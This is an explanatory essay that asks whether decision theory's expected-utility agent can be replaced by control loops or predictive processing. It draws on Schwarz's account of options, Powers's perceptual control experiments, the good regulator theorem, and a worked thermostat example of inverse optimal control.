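# Choosing among options: whether decision theory's picture of the agent can be replaced by control loops or by prediction

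## What does decision theory assume about someone who chooses?

Decision theory studies how beliefs and aims combine, or ought to combine, into a choice among acts. Economists use it to explain why people buy insurance, philosophers to work out what makes an action rational, and engineers to build machines that plan. The agent in the theory has options, expects certain consequences from each, and takes the option whose consequences are best on average. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, treats purposeful behaviour as the correction of errors. So does predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces the mismatch. Neither starts from a list of options. Whether such a description could replace the decision theorist's without losing anything depends on what decision theorists assume about an agent, and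 they disagree about some of those assumptions even though they share a formula.

Suppose a hungry walker finds a mushroom. It is either a paddy straw, which is delicious, or a death cap, which is deadly, and she can't tell which. (The example comes from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.) Her *options* are the acts she could take: eat it or leave it. The *states* are the circumstances outside her control that determine what each act would lead to. Here they are the two species the mushroom could be. An *outcome* is what she gets from one act in one state. Her *credence* in a state is how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 1. She is fairly confident that the mushroom is harmless, so she gives 0.8 to paddy straw and 0.2 to death cap. Her *utilities* are numbers for how much she wants or dreads each outcome.

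| | Paddy straw (0.8) | Death cap (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied (+1) | dead (−100) |
| Leave | hungry (−1) | hungry (−1) |

The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by the probability of the state that would bring it:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

Here P(s) is the agent's credence in state *s*, U is her utility, and the sum runs over all the states. Eating scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving the mushroom scores −1 whatever the species. The theory's central principle is that a rational agent takes an option with the greatest expected utility, so the walker should leave the mushroom, even though eating it would probably turn out fine. Eating would have the greater expected utility only if her credence in the paddy straw were above 99/101, or about 98%.

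Leonard Savage, in 1954, modelled an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and weighted each outcome by the plain probability of its state. Richard Jeffrey, in 1965, treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, things that can be true or false, and weighted each outcome by the probability of its state *given the act*. The difference matters when an act makes a state more likely. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter, considers a year of living on a boat, with utility 200 if the boat proves seaworthy, 20 if it doesn't, and 100 for staying at home. Say the boat is 40% likely to be sound as things stand, but 60% likely if its owner moves aboard and looks after it. With the plain probability the boat scores 92 and she should stay at home. With the conditional one it scores 128 and she should go. (Savage's remedy was to describe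 the states so that no act affects them.)

### What an option has to be

Nothing so far explains why the walker's table has the two rows it has. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) addresses this question with another foraging case. Someone finds a blueberry bush but thinks the berries may be tutsan berries, which are poisonous. Although she can in fact eat a blueberry, "eat a blueberry" can't be a row in her table. The probability of poisoning given that she eats a blueberry is about zero, so the danger would add almost nothing to the sum, and eating could come out best even if she were nearly sure that the berries were poisonous. An option must therefore include nothing the agent is unsure of. It must also be specific enough to distinguish between the acts open to her. "Eat something" is too general, because it covers both eating a berry and eating the cracker in her bag.

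Schwarz turns these intuitions into four conditions. An option must be something the agent can make true; otherwise a hiker at a junction might count as irrational for not flying. Every act open to the agent needs an option whose choice would bring it about. No option may be just a vaguer version of another, as "raise a hand" is of "raise the left hand". And the agent must be able to become certain of the option simply by deciding on it. "Eat a berry from this bush" seems to meet this last condition, but "eat a blueberry" does not.

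These conditions conflict, though each seems harmless on its own. Jeffrey described an experienced marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind, the distance and the quality of his rifle. He controls his aim so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of configurations of his joints, and the choice is voluntary because it responds to his goals and information. His decision table therefore needs thousands of rows. Each row should be a proposition he could become certain of merely by deciding, but he couldn't state even one of them in the required detail.

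Nobody can be certain of being able to perform even an act as simple as raising an arm, because there is a small chance that their muscles have just stopped working. If "raise my arm" were an option, it would score well just because a person who raises an arm isn't paralysed, and anyone who sat still would count as irrational.

One natural reply is to treat the options as mental, so that the agent chooses among *decisions* or *intentions*, and whether the movement succeeds depends on the world. Schwarz thinks this is on the right track but not sufficient. "I decide to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between the marksman's thousands of ways of doing it, and people can be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it. Jeffrey had instead let an option be a spread of probabilities over what might happen. A robot on a slightly slippery floor would then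 have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. Schwarz finds something deeply right in this, but asks where the robot gets the probabilities. If it learns that the floor is wetter than it had assumed, the option might change to 0.5 and 0.5, and some part of the robot has to work that out.

Schwarz's own proposal borrows from robotics. A robot's decision module ends by sending a motor command. For each command, or in a person for each inner control state that sets off behaviour, Schwarz adds a new primitive element, X\*, to the agent's probability function. X\* is only a tag. It describes neither the movement nor the nerve signals behind it, and nothing about the ordinary world follows from it logically. The agent has learned how each tag is connected to the world. Given X\*, for example, the probability of moving left might be 90%, or less on a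 wet floor. To decide is to become certain of X\*, and a reliable mechanism then produces the matching control state. These tags are his "virtual" option propositions. There can be as many tags as there are available decisions, so every act gets its own row in the decision table, and the agent can be certain of a tag without being rashly certain about arms or berries.

Schwarz acknowledges that the proposal has problems. Suppose a demon strikes people down whenever they are about to decide to turn left. A person with good reason to turn left still has the tag for it, though she can't complete the decision. Schwarz excludes such cases by restricting the theory to agents with full control over their decisions. A harder case for the theory is a person who only suspects that there is a demon. Her suspicion should count against turning left, but if she completes the decision to turn left, the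 demon can't have struck, so the calculation again leaves out the danger.

Classical decision theory also assumes a single point where beliefs and desires turn into action, whereas a hierarchy of control systems seems to lie between a human decision and the muscles. Schwarz leaves this hierarchy out as an idealisation, which he calls the lazy response. The omission probably does little harm for ordinary purposes, but it matters for a comparison with control loops, because an account of behaviour built from them would begin with that hierarchy.

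### Standard and procedure

None of this implies that anyone calculates expected utilities. The principle of maximising expected utility constrains which act an agent takes, given her beliefs and desires, but not how she arrives at it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with an agent who can turn left, turn right, or sit down, compute the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. Computing is itself an act that takes time and effort. Suppose turning left is worth 10, turning right is worth 8, and computing first reduces the payoff by 1. An ideal agent, whose credences already reflect everything that follows from her evidence, would turn left either way, so computing first is worth 9 to her. The principle therefore requires her to turn left without computing.

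Real people don't see every consequence of what they believe, so they can benefit from working things out. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, a reader is offered £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. An agent who saw every consequence of her beliefs would maximise expected utility by saying "181 and 457", but hardly anyone can work that out that quickly. The standard can therefore pick out an act that a limited agent has no way of finding in time. Designers of artificial agents sometimes add a second decision process that sets how much computing to do, allowing more when more is at stake.

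For most of the day, people act without working out which option is best. Someone who decides to walk to the shop and then does so without reconsidering at every corner will usually do what is best by her own standards. The same is true of brushing one's teeth out of habit, and a musician who stopped to evaluate each possible next note would ruin the performance. The textbook treats habits and rules of thumb as efficient ways of maximising, which the theory predicts that agents with limited time will use, whereas psychologists often present them as alternatives to maximising. The textbook's defence makes the theory harder to refute by watching how people decide, because finding that someone acted from habit doesn't by itself show whether her act was the best one available.

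Thoma distinguishes three uses of decision theory: guiding an agent's deliberation, judging whether an act was rational, and explaining or predicting what people do. A theory might be excellent for judging acts but poor as a guide if people who try to calculate expected utilities do worse than people who follow simple rules.

### Two readings of "maximise"

Thoma says that agents should maximise their expected utility, "or act as if they did". The second clause goes back to results called representation theorems. Savage, for example, proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, then there exist a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. One of the axioms is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The proof starts from her preferences alone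 and doesn't require her to have these functions in mind.

On the *as-if reading*, the credence and utility functions are just a convenient way to represent a pattern of preferences, and an agent maximises expected utility if she behaves as a maximiser would, whatever happens inside her. On the *psychological reading*, credences and utilities measure the agent's real degrees of belief and strengths of desire, which cause her behaviour. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that economists typically favour the as-if reading, which he calls behaviouristic, and philosophers the psychological one, which he calls mentalistic. He prefers the mentalistic reading for describing how people choose, but argues that normative uses of the theory require the behaviouristic one.

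The division is only roughly one between philosophers and economists. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a person's choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*. But Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should agree with the economists about what "preference" means in the models.

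The theorems can't settle the matter. They show that one *can* represent an agent with orderly preferences as a maximiser, but other representations may fit her equally well. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines several formal theories that yield the same preferences and finds that not all of them are psychologically equivalent. So even a complete record of an agent's preferences may not determine her psychology.

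The choice between the as-if and psychological readings matters to anyone who wants to replace the decision theorist's agent. If the as-if reading is right, a control loop whose dispositions satisfy the axioms is already an expected-utility maximiser in the only sense there is, so replacing one description with the other seems to change only the notation. On the psychological reading, however, the loop could act exactly as a person does and still lack the states that the theory is about.

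### Choosers, rivers and thermostats

Even the psychological reading assumes fairly little about mechanism. It requires beliefs and desires that produce the right act, but a habit might transmit their influence without the agent comparing options at the time. People who think about the design of artificial agents have a stricter notion, the could/would/should algorithm. It goes through a list of options (what it *could* do), estimates the payoff each *would* bring, and takes the one with the highest estimate (what it *should* do). This report calls such a system a *chooser*.

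Many things change the world in specific ways without choosing. A river cuts a valley, evolution has produced eyes, and a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, but none of them contains a list of alternatives with an estimated payoff for each. An observer could draw up a decision table for the thermostat, with "heating on" and "heating off" as its rows, but the table would exist only in the observer's notes, and the thermostat would work just as well without it.

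Whether a system is a chooser therefore depends on how it works internally, and its behaviour alone may not reveal this. One chess program might search its legal moves, score the positions they lead to and play the move with the highest score. Another might look up a stored move for each position. The two could play identical games, but only the first would be a chooser. Whoever compiled the stored moves may have compared many options beforehand. It is puzzling how a deterministic machine can work out what would follow from a move that it is never going to make, but chess programs do so all the time.

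The definition doesn't require that the options be conscious or put into words. Schwarz's tags would count as options if the system holds several of them and connects each with expected results, and if the comparison determines which control state comes about. An agent can also meet the definition at some times and not others. The walker may be a chooser when she hesitates over the mushroom but not when she brushes her teeth that evening.

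### What "without loss" means

An account of the walker could have no chooser in it, only loops that correct errors or a brain that makes its predictions come true. Three different things might be missing from such an account.

Most obviously, the account has to match her behaviour. It has to get right whether she would eat the mushroom or leave it, even in situations she has never met.

It also has to explain how her behaviour changes when her beliefs or aims do. A fixed rule, "leave unknown mushrooms alone", fits what she does today as well as the table does. But if a field guide raises her credence in the paddy straw to 0.99, eating scores −0.01 against −1 for leaving, so she eats. If her credence stays at 0.8 but she is starving, going without has a utility of −30, and eating is again the better act, at −19.2. The decision theorist gets both changes from the same few credences and utilities,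 by changing one number each time. An account that needed a new rule for each new belief or need might reproduce all the behaviour and still explain much less of it.

The last is the standard by which a choice counts as good or bad. Given a credence of 0.8 and the utilities in the table, the walker chooses badly by her own standards if she eats the mushroom, even if it turns out to be a paddy straw and she enjoys it. The theory distinguishes a bad choice from bad luck, whatever one thinks of the arguments that people ought to maximise expected utility. Even an accurate description of what she does doesn't by itself include that distinction.

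## How does a control loop reach a goal without comparing options?

A heated room is enough to show how a system can reach a target with no decision table inside it. The room loses 2 degrees in every time step. Its thermostat has a *reference value*, or target, of 20 degrees. At each step the thermostat measures the temperature, subtracts it from 20 to get the *error*, and makes the heater add 0.5 degrees for every degree of error. That 0.5 is the loop's *gain*. With T for the temperature:

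next T = T − 2 + 0.5 × (20 − T)

If the room starts at 20, the error is zero, the heater adds nothing, and the room drops to 18. The error is now 2, so the heater adds 1 degree and the room drops to 17. The next readings are 16.5 and 16.25. At 16 the error is 4 and the heater adds 2 degrees, the same amount the room loses, so the temperature stops changing. It stays 4 degrees below the target because this heater produces heat only while there is an error.

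A higher gain narrows the gap. With a gain of 1 the room settles at 18, and in general the shortfall is 2 degrees divided by the gain. But once the gain passes 2, each correction overshoots by more than the one before, so no loop of this simple kind can bring this room to rest within 1 degree of its target.

The usual remedy is a second term that accumulates past error. The thermostat keeps a running sum of its errors and makes the heater add a further 0.1 degrees for every unit of the sum. Suppose an engineer switches this term on when the room has settled at 16:

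| Step | Temperature | Error | Running sum | Heat from error | Heat from sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16.40 | 3.60 | 7.60 | 1.80 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 16.96 | 3.04 | 10.64 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 18.54 | 1.46 | 16.47 | 0.73 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 19.73 | 0.27 | 19.55 | 0.13 | 1.96 |
| Settled | 20.00 | 0 | 20.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then the stored term supplies the whole 2 degrees. (The sum also ends at 20, but this is a coincidence.) If someone opens a window and the loss rises to 3 degrees, the room cools for a while, and the new errors add to the sum until the stored term reaches 3 and the room returns to 20.

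The thermostat had one measurement and one output. At each step it calculated the output from errors that had already occurred, without listing options or forecasting consequences.

### Controlling a perception

William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, argued in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* that people and animals are built from loops like this one. His *perceptual control theory* starts from the fact that a loop controls its input. The thermostat holds its sensor's reading at 20, while the heater's output rises and falls with the weather. If someone leaves a candle under the sensor, the room can freeze while the reading stays at 20.

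Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that psychologists missed this because of how engineers draw control systems. Engineers show the reference value as an arrow entering the system from outside, because a human user sets it with a dial. They label the arrow "input", and psychologists took it for a stimulus. An organism has no such dial and sets its reference values internally. Powers also called these internal reference values purposes.

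Richard Kennaway, a computer scientist who has defended Powers's theory in online debates, uses this to argue against decision theory's picture of the agent. He argues that agents control their perceptions, not their actions. A driver in a gusty wind keeps adjusting the wheel, while her view of the lane hardly changes. If she picked the best movement of the wheel, made it, and then stopped correcting, the next gust would push her off the road. Kennaway adds that a controller does not need predictions, a model of its environment, utilities, or probabilistic inference. The engineer who designs a cruise control has to know how the engine responds to the accelerator, but the finished device just applies the gains that the engineer picked.

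Part of this disagreement is about the word "control". Engineers call the driver's steering the *manipulated* variable and her position in the lane the *controlled* variable. A decision theorist who insists that she controls only her acts is talking about the steering. Kennaway's claim about prediction and models is more substantial.

A single loop would not get anyone to the shop, so Powers proposed layers of loops, in which the output of a higher loop is a reference value for the loops below it. To flex a wrist, a higher loop changes the reference values of many muscle loops, and each of those adjusts its own muscle until the error is gone, so the higher loop doesn't have to calculate a command for every muscle. Powers proposed about nine levels, from muscle tension, through joint positions and sequences such as walking, up to principles and a person's conception of herself. His case for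 the lower levels draws on physiology, but he covers the top four in a single chapter with little evidence.

The layers solve an old puzzle about movement, according to *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020), a review by Maximilian Parker and colleagues. Reflexes hold the body's posture against disturbances, so they ought to resist any voluntary movement. If a higher loop changes their reference values, however, the same reflexes carry the limb to its new position and hold it there. (The theory also includes a process called reorganisation, which alters the loops by trial and error when an error persists.)

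The theory includes a method for finding out what someone is controlling, called the *test for the controlled variable*. The experimenter disturbs a quantity and sees whether the person's actions cancel the effect. The disturbance is needed because a controlled quantity barely moves, so an observer learns little by watching it. If a gust pushes the car sideways and the driver brings it back, she may be controlling its position in the lane. The angle of the steering wheel fails the test because she changes it freely. The experimenter must also check that she can perceive the quantity, since she can't control it otherwise.

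### The tracking experiments

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from experiments in which people keep a cursor in place on a screen. In the experiments that Powers published in 1978, a practised subject held a control stick and watched a short bar of light that could move vertically. A computer set the bar's position sixty times a second to the sum of the stick's position and a slowly varying random disturbance. The subject could detect the disturbance only by its effect on the bar. A typical run lasted a minute.

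Subjects kept the bar level with the centre of the screen, as asked, with an average error of about 2% of the full scale. The stick's movements mirrored the disturbance, with a correlation normally above 0.99 in magnitude, but the correlation between the stick and the bar was normally below 0.1. An experimenter who looked for the cause of behaviour by correlating stimulus with response would have dismissed the bar as irrelevant, although it was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance.

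Subjects did equally well when Powers asked them to hold the bar at another height of their own choosing, so neither the apparatus nor the experimenter fixed the reference value. He also had them move the bar in a slow rhythm. Without a disturbance, the stick and bar moved in the same regular way. When the disturbance began, the bar kept its rhythm but the stick moved irregularly. An observer who recorded only the subject's arm movements would have missed the rhythm the subject was producing.

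In another experiment, the computer made the same movement of the stick affect the bar more near the edges of the screen than in the middle. The relation between the disturbance and the subject's response changed to match, as the mathematics of a strong feedback loop predicts, and most subjects noticed nothing. Powers calls it a behavioural illusion when a precise, lawful relation between stimulus and response seems to be a property of the organism but is actually a property of how the organism's actions affect its senses.

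Next, Powers gave subjects four bars with four separate disturbances. The stick moved all the bars at once, two in one direction and two in the other, and each subject picked one bar to hold steady. He computed an index for each bar. The index is about zero when the bar varies as much as it would if the stick's movements and the disturbance were unrelated, and negative when something is stabilising the bar. The chosen bar typically scored between −4 and −9, and the others between −1 and +1 on short runs. When he covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

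Subjects could also control relations between the bars, for example by keeping two of them level or three in a straight line. Powers counted sixteen such quantities, and a person with one stick can control only one at a time. He says that people control whichever one they attend to. The loop explains how a subject keeps two bars level, but not why she keeps those two level rather than another pair.

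Powers also applied his equations to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its food supply at 2 pellets a minute. (The figures here are invented, but the formula is his.) If each pellet requires 10 presses, the rat has to press 20 times a minute, and if each requires 20, it has to press 40 times. If an experimenter adds 1 free pellet a minute at the original requirement, the rat needs only 10 presses, and with 2 free pellets it should stop. Powers reports that animals do press faster when each pellet requires more presses, and that they press less when given free food. He concedes that when the requirement is extreme, the effort itself would disturb the result. A single reference value predicts all these changes, whereas a list of learned responses would need a new entry for each requirement.

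*An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach* (Parker, 2018) describes how Richard Marken, a psychologist who worked with Powers, extended the method to layers of control loops. In 1986 Marken gave six people two game paddles and three cursors. Each paddle moved one cursor, a random disturbance affected all three, and the task was to keep the cursors a constant distance apart. The index averaged about −11 for the two distances but only about −1 for the positions of the two movable cursors, so people were keeping the spacing steady and letting the positions drift. Marken then made each paddle disturb the other's cursor as well, and people could still do the task. A model with four loops, two of which set the reference values of the other two, produced cursor movements that correlated at 0.98 with theirs.

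Marken (2014) later applied the test to people keeping a cursor level with a moving target. The result suggests that they control the angle between the cursor and the target rather than the vertical distance, which would be the obvious guess. Marken moved the two further apart horizontally, which changes the angle but not the vertical distance. His two participants tracked less well as the separation grew. A loop that controlled the angle reproduced this decline, but a loop that controlled the distance did so only when Marken added a blind zone that widened with the separation.

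People also track better than models with no feedback, in which the target's movement directly causes the hand's. Bourbon and Powers compared two such models with a control loop in 1999. Both failed once a disturbance acted on the cursor, while the loop kept tracking. In 1989, Marken and Powers reversed the effect of the handle in the middle of a run. Participants moved the cursor the wrong way for about half a second, as a loop with its sign reversed would, and then recovered. The basic loop alone can't explain this recovery, because it would have kept increasing the error.

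The 2020 review found only 13 studies, with 53 participants in total. By Parker's count, five of the studies had an author as the only participant. Parker includes Powers's 1978 paper among the five, but Powers refers to "subjects" and reports that a few of them complained that the handle was broken. Correlations between the models' movements and people's ranged from 0.961 to 0.999, which is extremely rare in psychology. But any model that tracks a target well will move much like a person who tracks it well, so a high correlation doesn't show that the two work the same way inside. Only three or four of the studies tested their models on data that hadn't been used to fit them.

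The studies that did so are more persuasive. One fitted a separate model to each of 20 participants' tracking, and each model predicted that person's tracking a week later better than a model based on everyone else did. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people who track a target correct differences between something they perceive and a reference value of their own. They are not direct evidence about how someone decides whether to eat a mushroom.

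Even within tracking, a plain loop doesn't easily explain how people follow regular movement. When a target moves unpredictably, people lag behind it by roughly 180 to 450 milliseconds, as expected if they respond to errors after a delay in the nerves. When it swings back and forth in a steady wave, the lag disappears. If the target vanishes for a moment, people can continue the pattern, though with errors in timing and size. Many researchers conclude that the brain predicts. In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) propose a simpler mechanism, in which a target's speed shifts its perceived position forward and an ordinary loop controls the distance to that shifted position. This needs no elaborate model of the world, but extrapolating from speed is still prediction, if only a fraction of a second ahead.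 Kennaway claimed that control doesn't *in general* need prediction, and the thermostat supports him, but people seem to use some prediction when it helps.

### The missing variable

In one of those online debates, a critic asked Kennaway how the theory would explain the way people look for a mate. The critic wanted to know what the reference value is, what turns sensory evidence into something comparable to it, and what the output is. Kennaway replied that the reference is having a mate. A person perceives that she lacks one and takes whatever steps she thinks appropriate. He added that anyone who could explain this down to the nerve impulses would know how to build a human-level artificial intelligence, and that it is unreasonable to demand that a new theory explain everything at once.

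The critic thought that this merely relabelled the problem. Newton's mechanics has no general formula for the paths of many bodies either, but it does provide a method for computing the path of any particular set of them, whereas "She controls for having a mate" provides no such method. Another defender of the theory suggested using Powers's test in imagination. To find out what someone controls by going to work, a researcher would ask her to picture staying at home and notice what seems bad about it. Perhaps her boss would shout at her, or she would feel irresponsible. This does provide a procedure, and it may turn up good candidates, but it relies on self-reports, which are much less exact than measurements of a cursor taken sixty times a second.

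The phrase "whatever steps she thinks appropriate" doesn't explain how she selects the steps. When a room is too cold, the sign of the error determines the correction, which is to add heat. A single person looking for a partner could join a choir, ask a friend for introductions or move to a bigger town, and neither the sign nor the size of the error determines which. In Powers's layered model, a higher loop can set goals for lower ones, so a defender can reply that experience has linked this error to joining choirs. The defender would then have to specify that link, which nobody in the debate could do for behaviour at this level.

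### Does the loop contain a model?

Kennaway's other claim, that a controller needs no model of its environment, seems to contradict a famous theorem. The title of a 1970 paper by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They inferred that the brain, so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

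In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together produce an outcome. The best regulators minimise the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The theorem concerns the simplest of these best regulators. Each gives one fixed response to each state, so its responses form a map of the states, perhaps a coarse one, since two states may share a response. The paper calls this map a model.

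The original good regulator theorem is narrower than its title suggests. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complicated. If two responses to some state lead to the same outcome, a regulator can choose between them at random and do just as well without being a model in the theorem's sense. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a heater that reliably kept the room at 5 degrees would get a perfect score. And the theorem assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, which *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes is false of agents with limited senses.

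A "model" of this kind also doesn't have to reconstruct anything. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) observes that a fixed rule for responding to what is in plain view is enough. He offers a repaired version of the theorem in which the best and simplest regulator does have to build an internal model, because an information bottleneck limits how much of what it has observed can reach the point where it acts.

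A stricter requirement comes from the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, a loop must contain a copy of the process that generates a disturbance if it is to cancel that kind of disturbance completely and keep doing so when the controlled system changes slightly. The heated room with a steady heat loss is the simplest case. The disturbance is constant, so the loop needs a component that can maintain a constant output when the error is zero. The running sum does this, and without it the room stayed at 16. If the heat loss rose and fell in a regular daily wave, a running sum would no longer be enough, and the thermostat would need a component that oscillated with the same period.

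So Kennaway is right about the first thermostat in one respect, since it holds its temperature steady, 4 degrees too low, with no such component. The second thermostat is harder to reconcile with his view. He defines a model as a piece of mathematics in which certain quantities correspond to properties of the thing modelled, and certain relations between those quantities correspond to physical relations. Once the room has settled, the stored term corresponds to the heat loss and changes when the loss changes, so it has at least a little of what his definition requires.

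Virgo and colleagues set out to prove a theorem that holds for every good regulator, including the simple artificial creatures that perform their tasks with no apparent model. They describe an agent with an internal state *x* coupled to an environment in state *y*. An observer decides which pairs (x, y) count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one collection R of good pairs that the two never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute a belief to each internal state:

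belief in state x = all the y such that (x, y) is in R

The belief is that the environment is in one of those states. Because the pair never leaves R, whichever of those states the environment was in, its next state will be one allowed by the belief attributed to the agent in its next internal state. The attributed beliefs therefore change consistently with the evidence, like those of a person who rules out what she knows to be impossible but sometimes forgets a detail. According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having such beliefs and as always believing that its goal is met.

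For rooms with different steady heat losses, let R contain every pair in which the room is at 20, the error is zero and the stored term equals the loss. An observer can interpret a stored term of 2 as the belief that the room is at 20 and loses 2 degrees a step, and a stored term of 3 as the belief that it loses 3. Within this R the beliefs never change, because the temperature, the loss and the stored term all stay constant. To attribute a changing belief to the thermostat after someone opens a window, the observer needs a larger R that includes the temperatures the room passes through on its way back to 20.

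On this account, a model depends on the observer as much as on the system, and it may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief we attribute to it under the theorem can never change, and Virgo and colleagues see little reason to take that belief seriously. A detective who eliminates suspects has internal states that closely follow the evidence. Most systems fall somewhere between the two. Conant and Ashby had concluded that designers must build a model if they want a good regulator. Virgo and colleagues reject that conclusion because their theorem also applies to doorstops.

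A thermostat with a rich model is a chooser only if it uses the model to compare possible outputs. A third design does this. In a room that is at 16 degrees and loses 2 degrees a step, it predicts that supplying 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees of heat would bring the room to 14, 16, 18 or 20 degrees, and it supplies 6 because 20 is nearest to the target. Engineers use more elaborate versions of this method, called model predictive control. The thermostat with the running sum may have an equally accurate figure for the heat loss, but it uses that figure only to set its one output and never computes the temperature that any other output would have produced.

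## When does a control loop behave exactly like an expected-utility maximiser?

A thermostat does not calculate expected utilities, but for some owners it does exactly what an expected-utility maximiser would choose on their behalf. A short calculation shows which owners these are.

Suppose a heater already supplies enough heat to cancel a room's steady loss, so that only draughts and sunshine disturb the temperature, and these average out to zero. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm (negative if it is too cold). Let u be the heat that the thermostat adds to the normal supply in one step (negative if it cuts the supply). Then

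next x = x + u + noise

The owner dislikes discomfort and also departures from the normal supply, which wear out the boiler. Her loss at each step is x² + r × u², where r is the weight she gives these departures relative to discomfort. Her utility is minus the total loss.

Leave out the noise for now. Doubling the starting error doubles every later error and every correction in the best plan, so it quadruples the total cost. The lowest possible total cost from an error of x is therefore p × x², for some number p. If the thermostat adds u now, the next error is x + u, and the best continuation costs p(x + u)². So the best u minimises

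x² + r × u² + p(x + u)²

The slope of this expression with respect to u is 2ru + 2p(x + u). Setting the slope to zero gives u = −kx, where k = p/(p + r). The minimum must itself equal p × x², and putting the best u back into the expression turns that requirement into

p² − p − r = 0

Since p + r equals p², the gain simplifies to k = 1/p.

If r is 2, then p is 2 and the best gain is 0.5. A device that only multiplies the error by 0.5 exactly maximises expected utility for an owner with these costs. No rule does better, even one that examines every possible sequence of future temperatures. The table shows the total cost of correcting an error of 4 degrees with different fixed gains, for two weights on effort.

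| Gain | Total cost if r = 2 | Total cost if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41.1 | 50.3 |
| 1/3 | 35.2 | 48.0 |
| 0.5 | 32.0 | 53.3 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 112.0 |
| 1.5 | 117.3 | 309.3 |

### From the gain back to the cost

An engineer who comes across a thermostat with gain k can run the calculation backwards and ask what its owner would have to care about. Since p = 1/k and r = p² − p,

r = (1 − k)/k²

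A gain of 0.5 gives back r = 2, the original weight on effort. A gain of 1 gives r = 0, because an owner who doesn't mind effort should remove the whole error at once. A gain of 1.5 also brings the error to zero, through 4, −2, 1, −0.5 and so on, but it gives r = −2/9, which means the owner would have to prefer more wear on her boiler. If she minds effort at all, she would do better with a gain of 0.5, which leaves an error of the same size after each step and uses a third of the heat. So no cost function of this form with r ≥ 0 makes the 1.5 loop optimal, although the loop reaches its goal.

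In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the general problem of finding every performance measure for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems that run in continuous time, with one control variable and quadratic costs. His answer uses the *return difference*, which an engineer finds by cutting the loop open, sending in a test wave, and subtracting the wave that comes back from the one that went in. A stable control law is optimal for some such cost exactly when this difference is at least as large as the test wave at every frequency. The return difference is also the factor by which feedback shrinks a disturbance, so an optimal loop does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Kalman valued the result because it connected optimal control with an older view of feedback as a way to compensate for unreliable components.

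Kalman's test doesn't apply to a thermostat that acts in steps. The letter *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a separate criterion for such systems. The loop with gain 0.5 has a return difference of only 0.75 for a disturbance that changes sign at every step, so it would fail Kalman's test, but it is still optimal. In continuous time, a room this simple can't overshoot, and every positive gain is optimal for some weight on effort.

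The 1.5 loop also becomes optimal if the owner's tastes can be stranger. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, allow the cost to contain the product of error and action. They prove that every linear rule that brings the error to zero is then optimal for some quadratic cost that is positive whenever the error or the action isn't zero. For the gain of 1.5, one such cost is

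x² + 2(u + 2x)²

This owner dislikes discomfort, as before, but she also wants every correction to be twice the size of the error. The only reason to attribute this odd preference to her is that the thermostat overcorrects.

One of their proofs starts from an even more trivial cost function, (u + 1.5x)². It penalises the thermostat only for departing from its own rule, so following the rule has zero cost. A gain of 2.5 is too high for the room ever to settle, but (u + 2.5x)² would make even that rule optimal unless the error were also required to shrink to zero.

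Each stabilising gain is optimal for infinitely many cost functions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying a cost function by a positive number leaves the best rule unchanged. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points this out. Most earlier studies removed this ambiguity by fixing the weight on control effort in advance. To recover that weight from behaviour, Cao and colleagues assume that the observer already knows how the system responds to control and at least the cost function's final-state term.

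### Why the noise drops out

The decision theorist's agent weights outcomes by their probabilities, and the thermostat has no probabilities in it. To see why it doesn't need any here, put the noise back. The next error is now x + u + noise, and the average of its square is

(x + u)² + variance of the noise

because the product of (x + u) and the noise averages to zero. The variance is the same whatever the thermostat does, so it raises the expected cost without changing the best u. With r at 2, the long-run cost per step is twice the variance. If the typical draught becomes three times as strong, the owner pays nine times as much, and the best gain is still 0.5.

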